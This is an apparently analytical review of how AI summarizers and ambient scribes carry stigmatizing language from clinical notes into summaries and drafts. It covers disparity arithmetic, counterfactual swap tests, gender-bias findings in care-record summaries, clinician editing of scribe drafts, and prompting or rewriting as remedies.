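Suppose 40% of group A's notes and 20% of group B's notes contain one stigmatizing term each. A model summarizes each note, dropping half of the terms in each group and adding none. Then 20% of group A's summaries and 10% of group B's contain a stigmatizing term. Patients in group A are still twice as likely to have a stigmatizing summary, even though the model carried over the same share of terms in both groups.

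If $p$ is the share of notes that contain a term and $s$ is the carry-over rate, the ratio between the groups' summaries is

$$\frac{p_A s_A}{p_B s_B} = \frac{p_A}{p_B} \times \frac{s_A}{s_B}.$$

The disparity in the notes therefore also appears in the summaries, multiplied by any difference in carry-over between groups. The table shows results for the same notes at different carry-over rates.

| Carry-over rate (A / B) | Summaries with a term (A / B) | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
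|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% (same as the notes) | 40% / 20% | 2.0 | 20 |
| 50% / 50% | 20% / 10% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 60% / 40% | 24% / 8% | 3.0 | 16 |
| 90% / 50% | 36% / 10% | 3.6 | 26 |
| 30% / 60% | 12% / 12% | 1.0 | 0 |

With rates of 60% and 40%, the model increases the relative disparity from 2 to 3 but narrows the gap from 20 points to 16. A company selling the software could therefore claim that summarizing narrowed the gap, a critic could claim that it made the disparity worse, and both would be right. Publishing the rates for both groups would let readers see why. In the last row, the disparity disappears only because the model treats the groups differently, which would count as bias under a test of equal treatment.

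Relative disparity can also grow when every term is equally likely to carry over into the summary. Suppose 40% of group A's notes contain three stigmatizing terms each, 20% of group B's contain one each, and the rest contain none. If each term independently has a 50% chance of carrying over, at least one term will appear in the summaries of 87.5% of group A's affected notes and 50% of group B's. The share of all summaries with a term is then 35% for group A and 10% for group B, so the ratio between the groups rises from 2 to 3.5. Researchers therefore need to report how many terms the notes contain as well as how many notes contain any.

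A common fairness rule can hide these differences between groups. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* (Cho, 2026) describes the disparate-impact ratio, which divides one group's performance by the other's. Values of about 0.8 to 1.2 are generally considered acceptable. When half of the terms carry over into the summaries in both groups, 20% of one group's summaries and 10% of the other's contain a stigmatizing term, a ratio of 2.0, which is far outside that range. But if researchers count the summaries without such a term, the ratio is 80% to 90%, or 0.89, which passes. When stigmatizing language is rare, almost any model will pass if it is measured this second way.

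### The counterfactual swap

A counterfactual swap tests whether the model treats the groups differently. Researchers change only the words that state the patient's group, such as names and pronouns, and leave the rest of the note alone. They then have the model summarize both versions with the same instructions and compare the results. For a note $x$ and two groups $a$ and $a'$, a model that passes perfectly would satisfy

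$$P(\text{summary} \mid x, a) = P(\text{summary} \mid x, a')$$

for every possible summary. In practice researchers compare features of the summaries, such as how many stigmatizing terms they contain.

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* that if a model gives different diagnoses to two patients who differ only in demographic group, the change of group caused the difference, but the test can't show why the model responded to it. However, software that draws words at random can also produce different summaries of the same note, so researchers need several summaries of each version of a note, or a large number of notes, to separate the effect of the group from chance.

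The choice of notes also affects whether a test finds differences between groups. McCalla and colleagues wrote 1,152 fictional cases and gave them to ten versions of language models. In clear cases of anorexia, the models almost always diagnosed anorexia whatever the patient's group. In ambiguous cases, the odds of a depression diagnosis were about six times as high for Black patients as for White patients. A test with only the clear cases would have found almost no difference between groups. The study measured diagnoses, but tests of summaries could have a similar problem. A model has little to interpret in "noncompliant with levetiracetam", but it could summarize "upset overnight after waiting 11 hours for a scan" by calling one patient distressed and another difficult.

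Swap tests are easy to repeat once the cases exist. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. This study also tested recommendations, and swap tests of summaries are much rarer.

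### A swap test on 617 care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested summaries of real records from a London local authority. The records were "pen portraits" from 2010 to 2020, in which social workers described what care an older person needed. Rickman used Llama 3 to correct typing errors and then to change each person's gender, and kept only pairs that matched in number of sentences and words per sentence. Rickman removed texts that wouldn't make sense or be comparable after a swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

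Four models summarized both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. All four are old by current standards, since BART and T5 date from 2019 and the versions of Llama 3 and Gemma date from 2024.

Rickman first used three classifiers to measure sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is. One gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records, so Rickman dropped it. The other two passed that check, but their scores were barely correlated (0.09). Both scored Gemma's summaries as more positive for women, by 0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1. T5's summaries were slightly more positive for men on both, BART's results were mixed, and Llama 3 showed no significant difference.

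Sentiment is a poor guide to stigmatizing language, however, because a phrase like "Admitted after a serious fall" sounds negative without blaming anyone. The word counts are more useful, especially for a category that Rickman calls subjective language, which includes "dirty", "excessive" and "rude". The male and female versions of the records contain these words equally often, so the ratio of their counts in the summaries is the ratio of the carry-over rates, $s_A / s_B$, unless the models added many such words of their own.

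| Model | Subjective words (women / men) | Other differences (women / men) |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6,323 / 6,684 | "emotional" 33 / 6; "anxious" 1 / 30 |
| T5 | 6,232 / 6,470 | "happy" 346 / 472 |
| Gemma | 22,143 / 22,153 | physical health words 14,391 / 15,065; "unable" 276 / 373; "disabled" 1 / 18 |
| Llama 3 | 14,958 / 14,767 | none significant |

After a correction for multiple tests, the only significant difference in subjective words was in BART's summaries, which used about 6% more of them for men than for women. This result is less certain than its p-value of 0.008 suggests, because the test treats every word as independent evidence, even though six summaries of the same record repeat much of the same content.

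The most striking examples of negative descriptors are in summaries about women. BART ended one woman's summary by stating that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left that sentence out for an otherwise identical man. T5 described a man as "reluctant to accept" a cream for a rash, while it said the woman "refuses care" and is "verbally and physically abusive". Rickman picked these from sentences with large differences in sentiment, so they show what can happen, not how often. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. The word is also partly a legal term, since under England's Mental Capacity Act an unwise decision doesn't by itself prove that someone is unable to decide. But Rickman is right that even one such sentence could influence a care worker, whether or not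 the overall difference is significant.

Gemma's summaries for men and women differed in what they emphasized and what they left out. In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", and the woman had "subsequent health complications". Men had a "complex medical history" where women had a "medical history". Women's summaries more often opened by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", which is why the word "text" appears 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Of the 34 single words that Gemma used at significantly different rates, none expresses blame, doubt or disparagement. The totals for subjective language differ by only ten words in more than 22,000, although Rickman writes at one point that Gemma used more of it for men.

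This finding is serious because a summary that understates a woman's illness could keep her from getting care she needs. But this harm is different from stigmatizing language, and a count of stigmatizing terms would miss it. Rickman also checked whether the models had invented any of 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million opportunities, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's diagnoses rather than adding diagnoses for men. The check didn't cover invented judgments about character or honesty.

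Rickman's published counts don't support Cho's later claim that Gemma softened women's cognitive decline and fracture risk into emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Gemma used more mental health words for men (3,623) than for women (3,351). The significant differences for "emotional" and "anxious" came from BART, which applied "anxious" almost entirely to men.

The absence of differences in Llama 3 is encouraging, and Rickman found the same contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma with about 400 synthetic records. But the list of subjective words is too broad to rule out differences in stigmatizing language. Gemma's summaries each contained about six of these words, so the list must include many that carry no blame, and the total could easily hide a difference in the few that do.

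### Comparing real patients' summaries

In the example where half of both groups' terms survive, a swap would show no bias, even though patients in group A would receive stigmatizing summaries twice as often as patients in group B. The swap would miss this difference because it doesn't compare group A's real notes with group B's.

The wording of a note can affect a model's recommendations even if the patient's stated group does not. Huang and colleagues found that all nine models they tested recommended less intensive treatment when a note contained stigmatizing language. A group whose notes contain more of this language could therefore get worse recommendations from a model that passes every swap test. Swapping the stated group also leaves in place the indirect clues to race that Adam and colleagues found in notes.

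An observational comparison avoids these problems by using each group's own notes and summaries, but it can be confounded if the groups differ in something else that affects carry-over. Suppose a model carries over 80% of stigmatizing terms from addiction clinic notes, where they often appear in headings, and 20% from other notes, whichever group the patient belongs to. If three quarters of group A's terms come from the addiction clinic and only one quarter of group B's do, the overall carry-over rates are 65% and 35%. This difference comes entirely from how many of each group's terms were in clinic notes, even though the model seems to favor group B.

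The clinician who wrote the note can have the same effect, since a doctor who puts judgments in the opening line probably passes on more of them to the summary than one who mentions them in passing on the third page. Note length matters too. In the experiment by Liu, Soni and Nguyen, Llama lost far more facts from long notes, so a group with longer notes might have a lower carry-over rate for that reason alone.

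Researchers can adjust for such differences or compare only similar patients. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* compared notes by race and ethnicity, adding possible confounders in stages and ending with clinical risk factors. Black patients had higher odds than White patients of having stigmatizing language in their notes. After full adjustment, they also had 19% higher odds of having language that respected their preferences or autonomy. This may be because clinicians wrote more about Black patients, which would create more opportunities for both kinds of language. Counting terms per 1,000 words would help test this.

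Adjustment can also remove part of what researchers want to measure. If clinicians diagnose opioid use disorder more readily in one group, a comparison within that diagnosis hides the consequences of that difference. Patients read the summaries they receive, whatever caused the wording, so it makes sense to publish both the raw and adjusted figures.

The definition of stigmatizing language can also affect a group comparison. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (Xue, Chayko and Singh, 2026) compared 366 MIMIC-IV notes about gender-expansive patients (those whose gender doesn't fit conventional categories) with 388 notes about matched patients. It analyzed the results with and without counting misgendering as stigmatizing language. Misgendering mostly affects gender-expansive patients, so including it captures a real harm but also makes finding a disparity more likely.

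The best design would use both kinds of comparison on the same notes. Suppose a model's carry-over rate is 60% for group A's real notes and 40% for group B's. If researchers change the stated group in group A's notes to B and the rate for those notes falls to 55%, about five points of the 20-point gap come from the model's response to the stated group, and the other 15 come from differences in the notes. Nobody appears to have published such a breakdown for stigmatizing language in summaries.

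### Small samples, intersecting groups and many tests

Williams and colleagues limited their emergency department study to 100 visits because expert review of the summaries took so much time, and few of the patients belonged to minority groups other than Asian or Black. If 2.5% of notes contain stigmatizing language, as Himmelstein and colleagues found, 100 notes would include two or three with stigmatizing terms that a summary could carry over.

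To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two carry-over rates at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [s_A(1 - s_A) + s_B(1 - s_B)]}{(s_A - s_B)^2}$$

terms in each group. For rates of 60% and 50%, that is about 385. With one term in 2.5% of notes, each group would need about 15,400 notes, and if one group made up only 5% of patients, the hospital would need about 308,000 notes in total. Researchers could reduce the reading by searching for notes with listed terms first, at the cost of missing other stigmatizing language. They would also need more terms than the formula suggests if many came from the same patients or authors. And if the detector makes more errors for one group than another, a larger sample won't fix it.

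Comparing carry-over separately by race and by gender can miss differences between groups defined by both. Suppose a model carries over 60% of stigmatizing terms for Black women and White men, and 40% for White women and Black men. If each group has the same number of terms, the rate is 50% for Black patients, White patients, women and men.

Subbiah and colleagues avoided this by analyzing Black women, Black men, White women and White men separately. They also compared summaries written with and without a sentence in the prompt stating the interviewee's race and gender. All three models listed self-awareness or personal growth among a Black man's core values less often when the prompt identified him as one. However, probably only about two dozen of the study's 154 interviews were with Black men, and the agreement between models offers limited reassurance because all three summarized the same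 interviews.

Invented cases make it easier to balance the groups, but the number of cases per group still shrinks quickly as attributes are combined. McCalla and colleagues varied six attributes, including gender, race, age and income, which produced 192 combinations. Each combination had three ambiguous cases, or 30 diagnoses across all ten models. The full data set is enough to estimate the average effect of one attribute, and perhaps of two together, but not to describe every combination reliably.

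Comparing more groups and more words also requires more tests, and some will be significant by chance. Subbiah and colleagues report shifts in 20 themes for four groups and three models, or 240 comparisons. If naming the group changed nothing, one-sided tests at the 5% level without a correction would still produce about 12 false increases and 12 false decreases.

Rickman tested thousands of words and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $k$ for which

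$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05.$$

The first $k$ results count as significant. Under standard assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false findings among them to 5% or less.

Such a correction makes it very hard to detect differences in rare words, which include most stigmatizing terms. BART used "unwise" only 17 times. If researchers tested 1,000 words and no other word differed, "unwise" would stay significant only if all 17 uses were about people of the same gender. Researchers could instead choose a short list of terms for doubt, blame and maligning before looking at the summaries, and test the total for each type. That would require three tests instead of 1,000, and they could still report the counts for individual words.

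## AI-drafted visit notes and what clinicians change in them

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinician's note from the conversation. By early 2026, experts estimated that about a third of US health care providers had access to one, KFF Health News reported. Because scribes work from speech instead of existing notes, studies of them are weak evidence of how models summarize a chart, but they do show whether clinicians remove stigmatizing language from a draft before signing it.

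### From conversation to signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how a visit note is drafted in stages. A phone or computer records the visit, and speech recognition transcribes the recording and tries to label who said what. A language model then turns the transcript into a draft note for the clinician to edit and sign. Each stage works from the output of the one before, so early mistakes can end up in the note. If the software attributes a husband's remark that "she never takes her pills" to the patient, the note could present it as her own admission.

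*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes in detail how one product, Abridge, works at a six-hospital network. After a note is drafted, a second model looks for claims that the conversation doesn't support, and the software can correct or delete them. This check could catch a judgment that the model invented, but probably not one that the clinician voiced during the visit. The physician can then highlight any part of the draft to see the matching passage of the transcript.

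A stigmatizing word can enter the draft because a patient, relative or clinician said it. It can also come from an old note or be added by the model. Abridge drew on earlier visit notes at this network, although most scribes don't read the chart directly. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a scribe added the word "denied" when it turned an exchange about whether the patient could "hear any voices" into "denied auditory hallucinations". The researchers considered this an accurate translation into psychiatric terms.

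Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch errors in drafts. Clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign, and they were in the room, so they should know whether "agitated" is fair. Review helps with clinical mistakes. *For the record*, a 2026 review of the field, cites evidence that checking speech-recognition notes cut the share with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Stigmatizing language is harder to catch, because clinicians use these words in their own notes and may see nothing to correct.

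### What changed in 66,297 note sections

The main evidence comes from *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, which compares AI drafts with signed text at UC Irvine Health's outpatient clinics in California. Clinicians there used two commercial AI scribes between late 2023 and mid-2025 and could insert up to four drafted sections into a note: the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan. The team collected 98,331 pairs of drafted and final sections but excluded 32,034 whose final text was empty, so the results leave out about a third of the drafts, including any that clinicians rejected outright.

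The team searched the remaining 66,297 pairs for 251 terms. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of drafts and 24.0% of signed sections. The share rose more in the assessment and plan (18.1% to 21.9%), where clinicians set out their own reasoning, than in the history (28.5% to 30.3%).

| | No listed term when signed | Listed term when signed |
|---|---|---|
| No listed term in draft | 48,016 | 4,074 |
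| Listed term in draft | 2,371 | 11,836 |

The team compared the two versions with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that changed. If editing were equally likely to turn a clean section into one with a listed term as the reverse, the 6,445 changed pairs would split about evenly, with roughly 3,222 in each direction. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(4{,}074 - 2{,}371)^2}{4{,}074 + 2{,}371} \approx 450.$$

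A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The test treats every section as independent, though one clinician may have edited hundreds of them, so 450 overstates the certainty. This probably doesn't matter, because 450 is so far above 3.84.

Clinicians were about twice as likely to remove every listed term from a draft that had any (16.7%) as to add one to a draft that had none (7.8%). Additions still outnumbered removals because nearly four times as many drafts had no listed terms.

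Even so, clinicians left most of the terms in place. They removed at least one from 23.2% of the draft sections that had any. Across all sections, they removed 4,014 mentions and added 7,253, so the total rose from 19,877 to 23,116.

### The trouble with the word list

"Control" and "believes" account for 52% of the mentions in the drafts. "Control" can suggest that a patient lacks discipline, but it also appears in "birth control" and "blood pressure under good control". The next most common terms include "failure", as in heart failure, and "unsure", which often means that the patient didn't know a date. The study doesn't report how many matches were actually stigmatizing. The share is probably lower than the 43.9% that Walker and colleagues found for possible labels, because they had first dropped several words that were usually harmless.

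But both of these words became less common after editing, so they don't explain why mentions increased. Without them, the total rises by 42% instead of 16%. "States" and "apparently" increased most, and together account for about three quarters of the net increase.

The table shows some of the changes. The study lists only the 30 most common terms in each category, so "≤" marks the highest count that an unlisted term could have. The last two columns seem to show the number of sections, not mentions.

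| Term | Mentions in drafts | Mentions when signed | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 | 1,101 | 831 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 | 619 | 481 |
| states | 360 | 1,674 | 67 | 1,176 |
| apparently | ≤38 | 1,148 | ≤8 | 853 |
| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 | 229 | 593 |
| failed | 201 | 413 | 38 | 230 |
| reluctant | 154 | 261 | 35 | 134 |
| refused | ≤38 | 167 | 12 | 109 |
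| unpleasant | 66 | 52 | 20 | ≤11 |
| drunk | 39 | ≤45 | 13 | ≤11 |
| unreliable | ≤38 | ≤45 | ≤8 | 13 |
| poor historian | ≤38 | ≤45 | ≤8 | 11 |

The team suggests that clinicians removed crude descriptions of patients, such as "drunk" and "unpleasant", and added subtler judgments, such as "poor historian" and "unreliable". That is plausible, but the numbers are very small. Clinicians added "poor historian" to 11 of 66,297 sections and may have removed it from up to eight others. Some of the removed words may not have described the patient, since "unpleasant" can refer to the taste of a medicine and "drunk" to water taken before a scan.

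Most of the added words look more like ordinary chart language. "Patient states" is a standard way to introduce what a patient said, though it can sound skeptical. "Apparently" is more ambiguous. In "apparently had a normal scan in Texas", it means that the clinician hasn't seen the scan, but in "apparently fell down the stairs", it may suggest that the clinician doesn't believe the story.

A companion study partly supports the more innocent reading. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, searched nearly the same set of notes for words that express uncertainty, such as "likely" and "possibly". In the sentences they reworded, clinicians removed 6,990 of these words and added 10,381. Clinicians may therefore add "apparently" because they generally write more cautiously than the software.

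Interviews with 30 Irvine clinicians who used Abridge suggest motives for some other additions (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Many edited drafts to meet billing or legal requirements. A neurosurgeon explained that insurers may not approve an operation unless the note shows that the patient first tried treatments such as physical therapy. Clinicians often record this as "failed physical therapy", which may be one reason "failed" became more common. The motive is administrative, but the phrase still makes the treatment's failure sound like the patient's. Similarly, "declined" may protect a clinician who offered a vaccine or test, and it is hard to see a much gentler way to record the refusal.

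Measured by the list, an edit can also count as an improvement when it makes the note worse for the patient. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined edits to 200 notes from the same health system. Clinicians removed or rewrote clauses such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition". Deleting that clause removes a listed term, but also the patient's own explanation of her symptoms.

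The list appears to leave out "denies", a word so common in medical notes that it would almost certainly have been among the 30 most frequent terms if the team had searched for it. One clinician in the interviews wanted the scribe to write "patient denies melena" (black stools caused by bleeding) instead of "black stool".

The study therefore provides good evidence that clinicians don't reliably remove this vocabulary from drafts, but much weaker evidence that their editing makes notes more stigmatizing. Reviewers could help settle whether it does by judging the added and removed terms in context, without knowing whether each came from the draft or the edited note.

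### New text and missing transcripts

Clinicians often add new text instead of rewording the draft. In the notes that Zhou and colleagues searched for hedging, clinicians deleted 216,199 draft sentences, reworded 52,542 and inserted 165,939 new ones. The inserted text averaged about 40 words per section, roughly a fifth of a typical signed section, and contained 88% of the hedging words that clinicians added. Many of the stigmatizing terms they added were probably also in inserted text, whether typed or pasted from a template or an older note.

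These figures suggest that clinicians used the listed terms more often than the software did. If all 7,253 added mentions were in text that clinicians inserted or reworded, that text contained about 2.4 listed terms per 1,000 words, compared with about 1.5 in the drafts. This estimate is rough because it combines two slightly different samples and is affected by the word list's problems.

Clinicians also probably didn't single out the listed terms for removal. They removed about a fifth of the mentions of those terms, but dropped or heavily rewrote roughly a quarter to a third of all draft sentences, assuming sentences averaged 15 to 20 words. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some terms may have survived in rewritten sentences.

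Without recordings or transcripts, the Irvine team couldn't tell where the words in the drafts came from. "Drunk" might be the patient's word, the clinician's or the model's. The source affects the choice of remedy, because a developer can change how a model paraphrases but not what people say in the clinic. It also affects how to judge an edit. If a patient said "I was drunk" and the clinician changed it to "alcohol intoxication", the signed note is more formal but not obviously fairer.

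No study appears to have followed stigmatizing terms from transcript to draft to signed note. The Irvine team proposes doing so, and linked transcripts like Abridge's would make it much easier. But researchers would have to plan ahead, because the network Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days.

### How closely clinicians review drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot with 31 volunteer physicians at UC Davis Health. Among the 960 notes with detailed editing data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The amount of editing varied widely by physician, with individual averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%.

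At the network that used Abridge, physicians accepted 80% to 90% of the text without changes in the drafts they decided to use, and the share rose as they gained experience. By one measure, though, they kept the generated note in only 29% of sessions. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed UK general practitioners, including 141 current users of scribes. Of these users, 41% reported correcting nearly all the generated documentation and 16% reported correcting 10% of it or less.

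These figures don't measure how carefully clinicians read. A physician may check every line of a good draft and change nothing, or rewrite the plan but only skim the history. Kuhn warns that fluent drafts may discourage close reading. Omissions are especially easy to miss because nothing on the page looks wrong.

The UC Davis physicians also checked 356 drafts for bias and reported it in four (1.1%), two of which they considered potentially serious. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 21.4% of Irvine draft sections that contained a listed term, because the two studies measured different things. Taylor and colleagues asked the Davis physicians whether a draft included or omitted information that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients. A physician could answer no for a draft that contained "poorly controlled" and "believes". The low rate could mean that the drafts were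 mostly fair, or that physicians didn't notice wording they would have used themselves.

Clinicians seem to have other priorities. In the 200 notes from Irvine, 40.0% of edits involved tests, procedures or orders, and only 3.1% involved empathy, rapport or politeness. The 30 interviewed clinicians said they edited for accuracy, detail for their specialty, billing and legal requirements, and a professional style. Bias and disrespectful wording weren't among the main themes. However, the interviewers asked about examples of five kinds of edits from their own earlier work, none of which concerned bias, so clinicians had little prompting to mention it.

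Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often shortened, moved or removed details of patients' social circumstances, including accounts of transportation problems. Such edits could make notes less fair even when they add no stigmatizing words. In the epilepsy example, a clinician might delete the canceled bus route to keep the note short but leave in the missed doses.

### Comparisons with unaided notes and between patient groups

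The Irvine figures don't show whether scribes make notes better or worse. Signed sections contained more listed terms than the drafts, but they may contain fewer than the same clinicians would have written alone. If clinicians use these terms more often than the software does, as the rough estimate above suggests, replacing much of their text with a draft could reduce the total even though editing adds some back.

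*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compares the documentation of psychiatric symptoms in notes written with an ambient scribe, with a human scribe, without a scribe in the same period, and before the software arrived. The researchers matched the visits on patients' social and clinical characteristics. Researchers could use the same design to study stigmatizing language by running a detector on the notes. An outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, came closer to a direct comparison by obtaining a clinician's note and a generated one for the same appointment, but it had only 18 pairs and scored their overall quality, not stigmatizing language.

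The Irvine team didn't compare patient groups either, so the increase could be larger for some patients than the modest overall figure. The team also combined results from the two scribes and all specialties. The hedging study found small differences between the two scribes, which is a reason to report their results separately.

Other research compares the quality of notes across patient groups instead of measuring stigma. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no difference in summary quality by patients' age, background or education, but quality was lower when patients switched languages during the visit. Kuhn cites a study of home health visits in which speech recognition was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Transcription errors could make notes unfair even if the model's vocabulary stays the same, for example if a garbled answer makes a patient seem confused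 or inconsistent. *Beyond Time Saved*, an evaluation framework from October 2026, still treats it as an open question whether scribes amplify, reduce or shift existing differences in how clinicians describe patients. Most published evaluations have covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, where transcription errors are least likely.

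## Instructing models to avoid the terms, and rewriting notes

Clinicians don't reliably remove stigmatizing terms from drafts, so some researchers have tried to make software do it. A hospital that summarizes the invented epilepsy note could instruct the model not to write "noncompliant", correct the finished summary, or rewrite the note before the model reads it. The first two methods change only the wording of the summary, while rewriting the note also changes the model's input, which matters if the same model later recommends treatment.

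None of the main studies tested instructions or rewriting on summaries. The evidence on instructions comes from answers to medical questions, and the evidence on rewriting comes from clinicians' notes and treatment decisions about fictional patients.

### Telling the model which words to avoid

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models 60 questions about alcohol and drug use, with and without instructions about wording. Stigmatizing language appeared in 35.4% of the answers given without the instructions and 6.3% of those given with them, according to *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*, an account from Mass General Brigham, the team's own hospital system.

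*Unmasking AI Bias* (Walter, 2025), an article for an addiction treatment website, describes the design in more detail. The questions covered alcohol use disorder, alcohol-associated liver disease and substance use disorder, with 20 on each. Two physicians checked every answer against guidance from the US institutes that fund research on drugs and alcohol, and a third settled disagreements. The instructions listed words to avoid and their replacements, such as "person with a substance use disorder" instead of "addict".

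If every model answered every question once, the number of answers with a stigmatizing term fell from about 297 of 840 to 53. Both accounts put the improvement at 88%, but the share of affected answers fell by 82%. The higher figure appears to be the fall in the odds:

$$1 - \frac{0.063 / 0.937}{0.354 / 0.646} \approx 0.88.$$

Either way, the improvement is large for a remedy that takes a few lines of text. But at a rate of 6.3%, a clinician who read 20 such answers a day would still see about one with a stigmatizing term.

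Some of the original 35.4% probably comes from the names of diseases. Questions about liver disease were more than twice as likely to produce a stigmatizing term as questions about alcohol use disorder, and "alcoholic cirrhosis" was one of the common terms. Weiner and colleagues' software deliberately ignored that phrase. Disease names are the easiest terms to fix, because "alcohol-associated cirrhosis" means the same thing as "alcoholic cirrhosis" and a model can swap them without knowing anything about the patient. "Noncompliant" is harder to replace, because a good replacement has to state what the patient did or didn't do, and the record may not include that information.

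A list of forbidden words can also rule out legitimate uses. Mass General Brigham's table of terms to avoid includes "clean" and "dirty", which makes sense for drug tests but not for wounds. An absolute ban on "abuse" would prevent a model from naming the National Institute on Drug Abuse, one of the two bodies whose guidance the physicians used. Recording that someone abused the patient would also be awkward.

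Answer length also complicates the comparison. Walter gives a rate of about 2.5 stigmatizing terms per 1,000 words. If terms occurred independently at that rate, a 100-word answer would have a 22% chance of containing at least one, and a 400-word answer a 63% chance. An instruction that only made the models write less would therefore lower the share of answers containing a stigmatizing term. Comparing rates per 1,000 words with and without the instruction would show how much of the improvement came from better word choice.

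A more serious problem with applying the result to summaries is that a source note can contain a stigmatizing label several times, and the model's task is to restate the note. In *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review of work on substance use, De Vries and Schaub (2026) report that the models in Wang's study used labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly when the question contained them, and that the models' behavior remained inconsistent and very sensitive to wording even after prompting. The 6.3% is therefore probably too optimistic for summaries of notes that already contain the terms. The nearest result for real records is from Yang's team, whose most successful prompt cut one model's stigma rate by 91.91%, though in its reasoning rather than in a summary.

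Models can use stigmatizing terms even when the prompt contains none. De Vries and Schaub cite work by Hackl in which models often used respectful language for depression and anxiety but were much less reliable about addiction, sometimes introducing stigmatizing terms. An instruction for a summarizer therefore has to keep the model from adding these terms as well as from copying them. A test that uses only notes with stigmatizing terms would miss cases where the model adds them to summaries of neutral notes.

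The physicians in Wang's study judged wording, so their scores don't show whether answers written under instructions to avoid the terms were as accurate or complete as the others. This matters more for summaries than for general questions about cirrhosis, because removing a forbidden word from a summary may remove the only mention of a missed dose.

### Whether newer models still need the instruction

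Wang's team used the model versions available in mid-September 2024, which are now more than two years old. In a 2026 commentary on language about substance use, Kennedy argues that newer models might not solve the problem, because developers may prioritize other improvements. This is a reasonable guess about incentives, not a measurement. Repeating the same 60 questions with current models would take little effort and would show directly whether the problem persists.

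Kennedy also points out that output varies at random, so a model that avoids the listed terms in testing may still use them in the clinic, and that some uses of a listed term are appropriate. Both are reasons to keep a person checking the text, which Mass General Brigham also recommends. But Kennedy warns that clinicians may have less time to check if the software lets them see more patients. Checking is also a weak safeguard against this kind of language, since *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* found listed terms in more signed sections than drafts.

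### Finding the passages and rewriting them

Software that corrects a finished text has to find the stigmatizing passages before it can reword them. In *Poor Detection, Strong Rephrasing* (Zhang, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o was much better at rewording these passages than at finding them. The study used 140 notes that clinicians had written when women were admitted to give birth, so the results apply most directly to rewriting source notes, but a hospital could run the same two steps on a summary.

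The rewrites averaged at least 2.7 out of 3 on removing the stigma, on clarity and on faithfulness to the original. ChatGPT was poor at detecting stigmatizing language. Columbia Nursing, describing the version of the study in the journal *Nursing Outlook*, reports that the notes contained about two stigmatizing passages each and that ChatGPT caught about half of them, though it did better with words that express doubt. Its precision was 0.41, so most of what it flagged was not stigmatizing by the team's standard.

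By these figures, ChatGPT would find roughly one of the two stigmatizing passages in an average note, miss the other and flag one or two harmless ones. If it had a 50% chance of catching each passage, it would catch both in only a quarter of the notes with two. Rewording harmless passages also adds risk, because each rewrite could change a fact, and the abstract reports occasional hallucinations.

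Some of the apparent false alarms may be reasonable disagreements. Several members of the team also worked on the obstetric study by Scroggins and colleagues, in which trained annotators reading whole notes initially agreed with a kappa of only 0.4. If people who had studied the guidelines disagreed that often, a model is unlikely to match their final labels closely.

The high scores for rewriting should also be interpreted cautiously. Neither the abstract nor the university's account identifies the raters or reports how well they agreed. If the scale ran from 1 to 3, an average of 2.7 for faithfulness could mean that 30% of the rewrites scored 2, or that 15% scored 1, with the rest scoring 3. An average is good enough for judging tone, but for faithfulness the number of bad rewrites matters more, because on a maternity ward one rewrite that omits a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion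 is worse than ten that are slightly clumsy.

Since the two skills differ so much, it would make sense to use a fine-tuned classifier to find the passages and a general model to reword them. Columbia Nursing describes a simpler plan, in which ChatGPT inside the records software would flag phrases as clinicians type and suggest alternatives. Clinicians would probably learn to ignore the flags if their precision were 0.41.

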